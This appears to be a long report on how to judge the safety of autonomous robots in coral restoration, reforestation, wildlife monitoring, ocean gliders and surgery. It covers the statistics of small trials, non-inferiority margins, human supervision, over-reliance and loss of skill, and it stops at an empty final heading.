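| | System releases a device | System does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologist would release | 191 | 94 |
| Ecologist would not | 129 | 586 |

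The ecologist would release a device in only 285 of the 1,000 images. A system that never released anything would agree with the ecologist about 72% of the time, so 77.8% agreement is only about six percentage points higher. About two in five devices would land where the ecologist would not have put them.

Raine and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system's accuracy is comparable to an ecologist's. To support this, they would need to know how often two ecologists agree about the same images, which they plan to study. If experts also disagree about a fifth of the images, the system may be nearly as good as the training labels allow, but if they almost always agree, it still needs to improve a lot.

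The system also has to be adapted to each new location. Davis, Corry and colleagues (2025), in *Translation to Deployment (T2D-01) Final Report*, list two unsolved problems: people have to label new images by hand, and there is no automated way to tell when the software needs retraining. Raine and colleagues tried replacing the experts' labels with labels from ChatGPT-4o, but the software's score for classifying patches fell from 87 to 70 out of 100. An uncrewed boat could therefore move onto an unfamiliar kind of seabed and keep releasing devices with no warning that its classifications had become unreliable.

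In November 2025, AIMS was testing the system only on crewed boats. bioGraphic's *Coral's Industrial Revolution* says the system can be "left to operate autonomously", but also reports that its lead engineer still hopes to get it running day and night, largely without people.

People did much of the work in the 2025–26 season. AIMS (2026) reports that participants deployed 44,608 devices from 13 vessels, despite delays in finishing some of the automated technology. AIMS plans to deploy up to 120,000 devices in 2026–27, according to Xinhua's *Researchers launch major coral restoration trial on Australia's Great Barrier Reef* (2026).

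The case for automation rests on how many corals future programs would need. Howlett, Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-program Management, Field Program and Trials (CAD-03) Final Report*, say that even a medium-scale program of up to 50 reefs would need 10 to 100 million young corals a year. Each device carries up to ten corals, so 120,000 devices would supply at most 1.2 million.

### Delivering coral and keeping it alive

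QUT lists a "100% success rate in delivering coral larvae to damaged reefs" among the achievements of its underwater robots, which include the starfish-hunting RangerBot. It does not give the number of deliveries or say whether the larvae survived, and the claim could be true even if none did.

Many larvae do not settle where people release them. *Larval Collection, Culture, Deployment, Translocation (MC-01) Final Report* (Doropoulos, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which two systems of pipes released more than 24 million larvae onto reefs. The team recorded only 7 to 10 settled corals per million larvae. The true number may be higher, because new corals are tiny and researchers can't inspect every surface, but even perfect delivery clearly doesn't ensure that many larvae settle. Holding larvae in place under tents for a few hours produced four to seven times as many settled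 corals as releasing them freely, but by three months so many corals had died that the differences between the methods had shrunk.

Corals that settle on devices before the devices reach the sea avoid this first loss, but many still die. Jurriaans, Lefèvre and colleagues (2025), in *Wave energy and other environmental drivers as predictors of seeded-coral performance*, followed devices at ten sites on each of three reefs. Whitman, Jurriaans and colleagues separately tested another species at one of these reefs.

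| Study and reef | Time in the sea | Devices with at least one live coral |
|---|---|---|
| Jurriaans and colleagues, Moore Reef | 18 months | 32% (8% to 76% at different sites) |
| Jurriaans and colleagues, Davies Reef | 17 months | 24% (4% to 52% at different sites) |
| Jurriaans and colleagues, Heron Reef | 27 months | 23% for one species, 13% for the other |
| Whitman and colleagues, Moore Reef | 1 year | More than 60% |

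At Heron Reef, survival was about 85% after three months, so an early check would have greatly overstated long-term survival. Jurriaans and colleagues also secured their devices in place, whereas a robot drops them. Dropping them may not be a disadvantage. In a trial that Doropoulos and colleagues describe, unattached devices did better than attached ones, although few corals were alive after 21 months.

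These studies raise doubts about how much a better seabed classifier would help. Jurriaans and colleagues found no environmental factor that consistently predicted long-term coral survival. Survival on a device had little or no relationship with the plants and animals growing around it, and conditions often varied more within a site than between sites. The effect of waves was also inconsistent. One coral species at Moore Reef survived best at calm sites, while the species that Whitman and colleagues tested did best at exposed ones.

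Jurriaans and colleagues chose sites for a study of reef corals, so their results do not show how a device would fare on plainly unsuitable ground. Doropoulos and colleagues attribute many of the deaths in their trial to smothering sand and unstable rubble, both often visible on camera. Software that chooses release sites is therefore more likely to improve survival by avoiding the worst places than by finding the best ones. Raine and colleagues compared only the decisions, not coral survival. A direct test would release devices on the same reef at places chosen by the software, by an ecologist and at random, then count the living corals a year or two later.

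Simpler measures may matter as much as the robot. *Coral-seeding devices with fish-exclusion features reduce mortality on the Great Barrier Reef* (Whitman, Hoogenboom and colleagues, 2024) reports that devices that kept fish away from young corals doubled their survival over eight months. Most corals without protection died within 48 hours. CSIRO's *New larval seedbox technology to drive coral restoration* (2025) reports that a box that releases larvae on the reef increased settlement up to 56 times. Doropoulos and colleagues give an average of 24 times and say a team can set up each box in under five minutes. According to the same report, hand-held scoops adapted from swimming-pool nets are the most successful way to collect spawn, although robot boats can reach shallow water that crewed boats can't.

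Coral deaths also raise the cost of each surviving coral. The lead engineer of the guidance system told bioGraphic that it should plant corals for about US$1 each, compared with about $8 for an existing method. If a quarter of the corals survived, each survivor would cost about $4. Deaths would raise the existing method's cost per survivor too, so a fair comparison needs survival figures for both.

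Good placement cannot protect corals from every danger. In Colombia, diving guides planted corals almost daily from 2018 and restored a significant part of their island's reef, then lost everything to a bleaching event in 2023. A robot could plant corals faster, but bleaching could kill them just as easily.

### Sowing trees from the air

*From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0*, a review of artificial intelligence in forestry, describes drones that spread seeds over large deforested areas at locations chosen by software. It says the method can achieve high sowing rates, "impressive" germination and lower labour costs. Companies can count the seeds a drone drops on the day of the flight, but this doesn't measure how many trees survive, since even seeds that germinate may die in their first dry season.

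Seedling survival can depend heavily on where seeds are sown. *The Recruitment of the Recalcitrant-Seeded Cryptocarya alba (Mol.) Looser* reports an experiment with a Chilean tree whose seeds were sown directly in the ground, not dropped by drones. About 20% germinated both in the open and in dense forest. None of the seedlings in the open survived, while 55% of those in dense forest did, or about 11 for every 100 seeds sown.

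Counting only germinated seeds would have made the two habitats look equally good. The open ground also more closely resembles the deforested land that seeding drones are meant to restore. This species is a difficult test because its seeds cannot withstand drying, and a hardier pioneer species might do much better in the open. Still, a company's promise to plant a million trees means little unless it also states how many should be alive after a set number of years and an independent party counts them.

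A seed that a drone drops in the wrong place does little harm, so a person does not need to approve each drop. People's judgement matters more beforehand, when they choose the species, season and ground, because bad choices can waste every seed even if the drone follows its route perfectly.

### Drones that follow animals

A survey drone can disturb wildlife without touching it. If people set the route and height beforehand, they can plan to stay well away from nests or resting animals, and the software only has to keep the drone on course. Following a moving animal requires more autonomy, because the software has to recognise the animal in the camera image, estimate where it is going and continually adjust the drone's route, height and distance.

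Distance is the most important of these decisions for the animal, and tracking it can conflict with protecting it. An animal is easier to recognise up close, so software designed only to keep it in view may move the robot closer. Setting a minimum distance that the tracking software cannot change avoids this conflict. The right distance depends on the species and the season, since driving a nesting bird off its eggs does more harm than disturbing one that is feeding.

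An animal can be stressed without running away, so a video of a herd that keeps grazing is weak evidence that a drone had no effect. A stronger test compares the animals' behaviour, and if possible their heart rate, before, during and after flights at several distances. Researchers have yet to do this work for some underwater robots. Marine Technology News' *Robotics Essential to Coral Reef Preservation Efforts* (2026) describes a review of autonomous underwater vehicles on coral reefs that lists the vehicles' ecological effects among the subjects future research must assess.

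### Underwater gliders that work alone for months

An underwater glider moves by changing its buoyancy. As it sinks and rises, its wings turn part of the vertical movement into forward movement. It uses so little energy that it can collect ocean measurements for months.

Pilots on shore choose a series of locations, called waypoints, for an underwater glider and adjust the settings that control how it dives. Each time the glider surfaces, it calculates a new heading straight towards the next waypoint, according to *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026). It surfaces several times a day, far too often for pilots to monitor each surfacing. If new instructions fail to arrive by satellite, the glider continues with the last set it received, which may be well out of date.

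While submerged, an underwater glider estimates its position from its depth and the angle of its dive. When it surfaces, it compares the estimate with its actual position and attributes the difference to the current, as *Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Verified by Deployment Data* (2022) describes. Navigation errors can build up during a dive, but the next surfacing reveals them.

The glider's missions are long, but it makes few decisions during them. People choose where it goes and what it measures, and the standard method steers it toward the next waypoint. It does not have to find a target or judge whether an action would harm anything. The 2026 paper investigates software that would give the glider somewhat more autonomy by planning each dive according to its condition and surroundings.

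*General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023) lists shark attacks, lost wings and sea life attaching itself to the vehicle among the causes of glider failure. Ships are also a danger, so a glider surfaces only briefly and sends only a small part of its data. Pilots may therefore know little more than whether the glider is rising and sinking as expected. The paper presents software that looks for unusual speed, heading or movement, and its results matched the analyses pilots made after the missions.

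To estimate how many gliders will return, an operator needs a loss rate that accounts for mission length, not just a list of causes. If a glider had a 1% chance of being lost each week, for example, the chance of losing it would be about 4% on a four-week mission and 23% on a 26-week mission, even though it was equally reliable on both. The operator should also count missions that end early separately from lost vehicles, because a recovered glider can go to sea again and may still hold useful data.

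### Which jobs already run without a person watching

Glider navigation is the clearest example of a job that a robot can do for months with only occasional human attention. This is acceptable because the glider moves slowly, people set its destination, and its regular contact with shore gives them a chance to notice problems. If it fails, the likely loss is the vehicle and some of its data.

Monitoring young corals in tanks also suits automation. Davis and colleagues describe a network of six cameras that monitored coral spawn in 2024. Larvae can die off within hours, so frequent automated counts can warn staff sooner than occasional manual ones. The cameras do not touch the corals, and staff can check a surprising count by hand. The alarm needs more work before it can handle a wider range of problems.

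Coral-planting boats have run their routes mostly by themselves, but for hours rather than months. A single badly placed device does little harm, so it is reasonable to let the software release devices without approval. However, a boat that plants thousands of corals in the wrong places appears to be working normally, whereas a glider in trouble may miss its next contact, which alerts its operators. Until developers can detect such planting errors automatically, someone needs to check a sample of the boat's decisions at each new reef.

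## How many successful trials show that a robot is safe enough

A robot that has never failed in testing may still fail often in use, because a short run of successes can be luck. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often the robot could plausibly fail, given its test results. The usual calculations assume that the trials resemble the intended use and are independent of one another, but robot tests often violate both assumptions.

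### What a few successes can show

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Researchers conventionally reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The robot in *SRT-H* completed its part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31% (1 − 0.05<sup>1/8</sup>). A robot that failed on three organs in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time.

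The 31% is a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the side of underestimating the failure rate. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit on the failure rate is higher and therefore more cautious. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which means a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The one-sided limit on the failure rate for the same result is 13.9%. Both are correct, but anyone comparing two robots needs the same kind of limit for each.

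If some trials fail, the calculation gives both a lower and an upper limit for the success rate. The robot tested by Yee and colleagues completed three of four appendectomies in live rabbits, and the exact two-sided 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. A robot with a success rate at the lower limit would have only a 2.5% chance of completing three or more of four operations, and one at the upper limit would have a 2.5% chance of completing three or fewer.

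A simple "plus or minus" is unreliable with so few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, puts the uncertainty after ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way near 50% success, and 19 points near 90%. Adding 19 points to 90% gives an impossible 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives its two ends as

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

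where *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nine successes in ten trials give an interval of 60% to 98%, and ten in ten give 72% to 100%. For the rabbits, the formula gives 30% to 95%, much narrower than the exact interval, so the choice of method matters when there are only four animals. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about a single task.

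A confidence interval does not account for a change in operating conditions. In *SurgVIL* (2026), a surgical policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials of a needle task on a practice pad, which gives an exact confidence interval of 62% to 97% for its success rate. On pig liver and gallbladder tissue, it succeeded in only one of 20 trials. When trained on twice as many demonstrations of the same kind, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the pad and none of 20 on the pig tissue.

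### Rare injuries need thousands of trials

For a severe injury, a regulator or hospital would usually start from the highest acceptable rate and ask how many trials could show that the robot is below it. Solving the same equation for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. For eight trials, the rule gives a *p* of 37.5% instead of the correct 31%.

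| Trials without a single event | Highest rate still possible (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Researchers can choose a confidence level other than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for the case where no events occur, which works at any confidence level. Showing that an event rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,530 event-free trials at 99% confidence, compared with about 1,000 at 95%.

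Injury to the bile duct, the tube that carries bile to the bowel, is a serious complication of gallbladder removal. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports it in 0.23% of keyhole operations without a robot. To show that its robot does better, a developer would need about 1,300 operations in a row without this injury. A trial on eight organs provides almost no information about the injury rate, because a robot that injured the duct in 3% of operations, 13 times the surgeons' rate, would still have a 78% chance of completing eight without an injury.

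Even a good robot can fail a test that allows no injuries. If its true injury rate were 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% limit, it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A trial with one injury can still meet the limit, but it needs about 1,580 operations instead of about 1,000, and a trial with two injuries needs about 2,100. Developers should set the number of operations and the permitted number of injuries before the trial, because otherwise they can keep adding operations until the result looks good.

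A count of zero harms also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how carefully researchers searched for harm, in how many patients and for how long. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* explains that bile leaks tend to appear early and narrowing of the duct late. A trial that ends when patients go home would therefore miss many of the late injuries, and a trial on organs from dead pigs would miss all of them because dead tissue can't develop them. For conservation robots, finding no dead native animals is weak evidence of safety unless staff searched for them.

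Simulation can reduce the number of physical trials developers need, but proving that a severe injury is rare would still take thousands. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that combines real and simulated trials. It saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the paired results correlate strongly, and none if they barely correlate. Cutting 3,000 operations by a quarter would still leave 2,250.

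### Long procedures and recovery

A robot that succeeds at each task 99% of the time would complete a 17-task procedure like SRT-H's 84% of the time (0.99<sup>17</sup>), if failures are independent and it never recovers from one. To complete 99% of such procedures, it could fail no more than about once in 1,700 tasks.

Counting tasks instead of organs does not make the evidence for SRT-H stronger. If its 136 successful tasks on eight organs were independent, they would limit the failure rate to about 2.2% per task. Over the 17 tasks performed on each organ, that compounds to the same limit of 31% per organ.

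Recovering from failures raises a robot's success rate considerably. If a task succeeds at first with probability *s* and the robot recovers from a share *r* of its failures, the final success rate per task is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

| Share of failures the robot recovers from | Success per task | Success over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 84% |
| Half | 99.5% | 92% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 98% |

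SRT-H relied on correcting its own mistakes, which it did about six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times across the eight organs, according to ZME Science. According to the *SRT-H* project page, no learning system is free of mistakes, and a robot should be able to recover from small, non-critical ones.

Suppose, however, that the robot recovers from nine in ten failures, but in the tenth it cuts through the wrong tube. The last row of the table then means an irreversible injury in about 1.7% of operations. A robot that stopped and asked for help in that same 1.7% would have the same success rate.

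People can also help a robot recover from errors. In the suturing trial by Wang and colleagues, the robot handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly while a surgeon sewed, but it completed only three of five runs of five stitches. If stitches were independent, a 92% success rate per stitch would predict that about 66% of runs would succeed, close to the 60% observed. The surgeon could also nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. The 92% therefore measures the robot and surgeon together and would be misleading as evidence for a robot without that help.

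### Repeated attempts on the same organ

Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EndoRSI*, tested a robot that steers an endoscope through windpipes from slaughtered pigs. It succeeded in all 21 attempts, seven on each of three windpipes. If those attempts are treated as independent, the two-sided Wilson interval for the success rate has a lower limit of 84.5%. The researchers then tested the same policy on three new windpipes, and it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts (76%).

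Chance may explain part of the drop. The researchers had also changed the test order, from each method making its seven attempts in a block to the methods taking turns. But three other automated methods also did worse in the second round, falling from 9, 9 and 11 successes in 21 attempts to 2, 5 and 4. A factor shared by the attempts within a round, such as the shape of the windpipes or the test procedure, probably affected all four methods. An experienced operator and a novice, working by remote control, each succeeded in all 21 attempts on the second set, so it was not too difficult for people.

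Attempts on the same windpipe share its width, curves and surface, so the second attempt provides less new information than the first. Statisticians call this clustering. Ng and colleagues therefore treat the windpipes as the independent units. If a windpipe counts as a success only when all seven attempts succeed, the robot succeeded on all three windpipes in the first round and on none of the three in the second. Succeeding on three out of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

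The attempts are equivalent to somewhere between three and 21 independent trials. A standard formula estimates this effective number as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number per windpipe and *ρ* measures how similar the results on the same windpipe are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

| Similarity *ρ* | Effective number of trials | Highest failure rate still possible |
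|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from a perfect score, because every attempt had the same result. They need to test more windpipes, and extra attempts on the same three would not be a substitute. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise says that for robots that handle new objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts.

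*Physical AI* adds that trials can be related through a shared set-up or operator, or through continuous running. For example, the four rabbit operations took place on one day, so they reveal little about how the system would perform with another team or after being dismantled and rebuilt.

In conservation, trials may be clustered by reef, site or individual animal. Ten thousand photographs from one dive share the same water, light and coral, so they cannot show whether a detector will work on another reef. The 528 passes by Tasmanian devils in the Felixer trial may include repeat passes by the same animals.

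### Rare targets and wrong injections

For a robot that kills pests, the risk to other animals depends on how common the pest is. The detector's sensitivity is the share of starfish it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of other objects it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 99.4%, the accuracy QUT announced for RangerBot without explaining what it had measured.

| | 1,000 starfish among 10,000 objects | 10 starfish among 10,000 objects |
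|---|---|---|
| Starfish injected | 994 | About 10 |
| Other objects injected | 54 | About 60 |
| Precision | 95% | 14% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The number of wrong injections hardly changes, because nearly all the objects are something else in either case, but on the second reef there are few correct injections to set against them. In general, if *π* is the share of objects that are starfish,

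precision = sensitivity × *π* / (sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*))

A successful control program moves a reef from the left column towards the right, because each pass leaves fewer starfish but almost as many other objects. A robot that was acceptable during an outbreak may therefore do more harm than good by the end of the cull. To keep a precision of 95% with ten starfish among 10,000 objects, the robot could mistake only about one in 19,000 other objects for a starfish. Confirming that rate would require testing the robot on about 57,000 other objects without a single mistake.

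The same applies to Felixer. If cats had been a tenth as common in the New South Wales trial and nothing else had changed, the devices would have fired at about 29 cats and the same 11 non-targets, and precision would have fallen from 96% to about 73%. Managers should therefore decide in advance how low pest density must fall before they switch such a device off or have a person approve each shot.

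### Safe compared with what

No failure rate is safe or unsafe in itself, because the patient or reef will also face risks without the robot. For gallbladder removal the natural comparison is a surgeon, but surgeons do not have a single rate of bile duct injury. Large studies report 0.08% to 0.3%, according to Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues (2024), in *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The range is wider once smaller or differently selected groups are included:

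- **Definition.** *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives 0.1% for major injuries in planned keyhole operations and 0.4% for injuries of every type. In emergencies the rates are 0.3% and 0.8%.
- **Patients.** *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists a British study of 572,223 patients with a rate of 0.09%, which counted only injuries that needed reconstruction. It also lists a New Zealand study with a rate of 3.28% among 183 patients who had already needed treatment for stones in the duct.
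- **Period.** An analysis cited in *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* found that the rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

The benchmark also depends on the surgeon's tools. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found a bile duct injury rate of 0.72% when surgeons operated through a robot, about three times the rate for keyhole surgery without one. The ratio was similar among low-, medium- and high-risk patients. A developer who chose 0.72% as the benchmark would need about 415 injury-free operations, compared with about 1,300 for the keyhole rate. The lower rate is the fairer benchmark because keyhole surgery without a robot is the usual treatment.

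A robot tested on easy cases should also be compared with results from easy cases. The SRT-H team excluded training organs with unusual anatomy, so a more suitable comparison would be low-risk patients, whose keyhole injury rate was 0.15%. Showing that the robot's rate is lower would take about 2,000 operations without an injury. The team has not claimed to have shown this. Its leader, Axel Krieger, told Science Friday that the study was meant to demonstrate feasibility and did not compare the robot very thoroughly with expert surgeons.

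For pest control, the comparison is with a diver or a poison bait, whose rate of harm to other animals would have to be measured in the same way as the robot's. For patients, the alternative is sometimes no treatment, so a stroke patient who cannot reach a specialist in time might benefit from a robot that performs worse than the specialist. That would not justify using the same robot in a hospital with a specialist on duty.

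### How much worse is acceptable

A developer can use a trial to show that a robot is not worse than a surgeon by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin, but not to prove that their failure rates are exactly the same. The researchers choose the outcome and the margin before the trial, measure the difference in that outcome between robot and surgeon, and calculate its confidence interval. They can claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin.

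This is a stricter test than finding "no significant difference", which a very small study will nearly always find. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. A study with 20 trials per policy could easily miss a real difference of this size.

If surgeons and a robot both complete a task 95% of the time, and doctors would accept a robot that succeeds up to five percentage points less often, a trial with about 235 operations in each group would have an 80% chance of showing that the robot is within that margin (non-inferiority), using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. For bile duct injury, with a rate of 0.23% in both groups and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the same calculation gives about 28,000 operations in each group.

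A dangerous robot could pass the smaller trial. Injuring the duct three times as often as surgeons do would lower the robot's success rate by less than half a percentage point, well within the five-point margin. The robot would also have about a one-in-five chance of causing no such injury in 235 operations. Severe harm therefore needs a limit separate from the overall success rate.

Published safety studies can be too small to detect the differences in risk they target. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to compare liver problems in 1,250 treated patients and 10,000 others. Its stated margin allowed a rate at most 5% higher in the treated group (a ratio of 1.05). But at the assumed rate of 0.5%, the treated group would have only about six cases, and one extra case would raise its rate by about 16%. Groups of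 this size could rule out roughly a threefold increase, but not a 5% increase.

An average success rate can also hide a high failure rate in a minority of patients. A robot that always succeeds in the 95% of patients with ordinary anatomy and fails in a fifth of the others has an overall success rate of 99%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. Among 1,000 injury-free operations, only about 50 would involve unusual anatomy, so the injury rate for those patients could still be as high as about 6%.

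## How human supervisors and automatic safeguards catch failures

A human supervisor makes an unreliable robot safer only by correcting its failures before they cause serious harm. A common argument for using such a robot is that someone will be watching and can step in, and patients tend to expect this. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, a 2026 interview study, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even while the robot did the surgical work, and they wanted the surgeon to intervene if necessary.

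### How long a rescue takes

To rescue a procedure, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, take over the controls and repair the damage. If these five steps were independent and the supervisor managed each one 95% of the time, the whole rescue would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

The robot keeps moving until the supervisor has taken over, so the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the time the supervisor needs. Fischer's team at King's College London, for example, built a robot that steers a guidewire towards the brain for stroke treatment, and limited its software to pushing the wire at 40 millimetres per second (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*).

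| Time until the supervisor stops the wire | Distance at 40 mm per second | Distance at 5 mm per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 20 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 1 second | 40 mm | 5 mm |
| 3 seconds | 120 mm | 15 mm |

A lower speed limit gives the supervisor more time to react but lengthens the procedure. If a supervisor needs two seconds to stop the wire and it must not travel more than 5 millimetres in that time, the limit has to be 2.5 millimetres per second. At that speed, the wire would take nearly three minutes to cover the 425-millimetre route in the experiment. Clinicians steering the same robot took a median of about one minute.

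With a cutting tool, a supervisor may not have time to prevent harm. In the rabbit appendectomies, the policy applied electric current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal. If a surgeon took two seconds to notice a mistake and switch off the current, two-thirds of a continuous three-second burn would already have happened. A surgeon also can't undo a cut the way they can pull a wire out of the wrong artery.

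### Sharing control with an unreliable catheter robot

Fischer and colleagues directly tested whether people can compensate for a poor policy. They trained the policy by trial and error in a simulator, where it steered the wire from the aortic arch to one of two arteries on the right side of the neck in 81% of runs. They then ran it 200 times on a real robot, with X-ray images and a 3D-printed model of the same patient's vessels, and it succeeded in only 23% of runs. Unfamiliar anatomy cannot explain the drop, since the vessels were the same. They suggest that small errors in control and tracking, and differences between simulated and real conditions, add up over a long route.

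The team also asked 13 people to do the task in the printed model. Ten were specialists in treating blood vessels of the brain, one was a trainee in general interventional radiology, and two were medical students. Each tried several ways of sharing the work with the same policy, with up to four minutes per run.

| Mode | Who moves the wire | Success | Median usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
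| Manual | Clinician, by hand | 100% | Not assessed |
| Remote control | Clinician, through the robot | 95% | 75 |
| Advice | Clinician, through the robot, with suggestions on a screen | 92–97% | 57.5 |
| Software advances | Software pushes and pulls, clinician turns | 38% | 50 |
| Software turns | Software turns, clinician pushes and pulls | 92–97% | 72.5 |
| Copilot, fixed section | Software does both on one set part of the route | 92% | 77.5 for both copilot modes |
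| Copilot, clinician's choice | Software does both whenever the clinician holds down a button | 97% | 77.5 for both copilot modes |
| Full autonomy | Software | 23% | Not assessed |

The 38% result is strong evidence that a person's presence is not enough. In that mode a clinician took part throughout every run, but the software often pushed the wire forward before the clinician had finished turning it, trapping it in the wrong branch. When the roles were reversed, the clinician could slow down or stop before a junction until the tip pointed the right way. The clinician was therefore much more effective when controlling the forward movement, which committed the wire to a branch.

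In the copilot mode with the best result, clinicians often switched the software on at the start of the route or after failing to get past a difficult junction themselves. They tended to switch it off when it chose the wrong branch. To take over, they only had to release the button. But some participants said the software left the wire in a bad position that took extra work to correct.

No mode had a supervisor who only watched and stepped in when needed. The high success rates come from clinicians who steered for part of each run and already had a hand on the controls, so the rates may not hold for someone who has been watching for an hour.

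The software also added little or nothing to what clinicians could do with the robot alone. The difference between 97% and 95% is about one run, and the copilot modes were not significantly faster than remote control. Participants rated their workload lowest in the copilot modes and highest when the software advanced the wire, where effort averaged 3.7 out of 5. However, no two modes differed reliably in these ratings. Eight of the 11 doctors ranked working by hand first, but they always did the manual runs last, so practice may have helped them there.

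Participants could also correct mistakes in the plastic model without consequences. A run counted as a success if the wire reached the target artery, even if it had strayed into a wrong one first. In a patient, each detour could injure a vessel. Fischer and colleagues cite a trial of the stroke treatment in which 1% of procedures perforated a vessel and 2% tore a vessel's lining.

### Attention, over-reliance and loss of skill

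Surgeons can lose track of their surroundings even when they control every movement. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a 2023 review, describes surgeons who become so absorbed in the console that they block out the rest of the room, and robot arms then collide with each other, an assistant or the patient. Bedside staff can compensate by speaking up. *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* lists communication from the team as one way to keep the surgeon aware of what is happening.

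But the 2023 review adds that the bedside team may itself disengage, because the robot leaves it less to do. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot is in much the same position. The better the robot performs, the less the surgeon has to do, and the harder it may be to stay alert for a rare failure.

People can also see a problem and still trust the machine. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may accept incorrect output without enough scrutiny. How software presents its output can make this worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes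 that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify.

For a robot with an automatic alarm, the greater concern is errors of omission, in which supervisors miss a failure because the alarm didn't sound. Supervisors who learn that the alarm catches most failures may stop looking for those it misses.

A supervisor also needs the skill to finish the operation. The best evidence on whether automation erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor handles the instrument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced the software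 and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software, and counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

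| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with the software than before it, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

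The effect could be larger with an autonomous robot. Doctors in both studies kept practising the physical task, whereas someone who supervises a robot practises it only when the robot fails. If a robot failed once in 200 operations and a surgeon supervised 100 a year, the surgeon would take over about once every two years, probably in a difficult case. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform as well after guidance is removed. Hospitals could test supervisors in the same way by having them regularly complete whole operations without the robot.

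### Limits and interlocks

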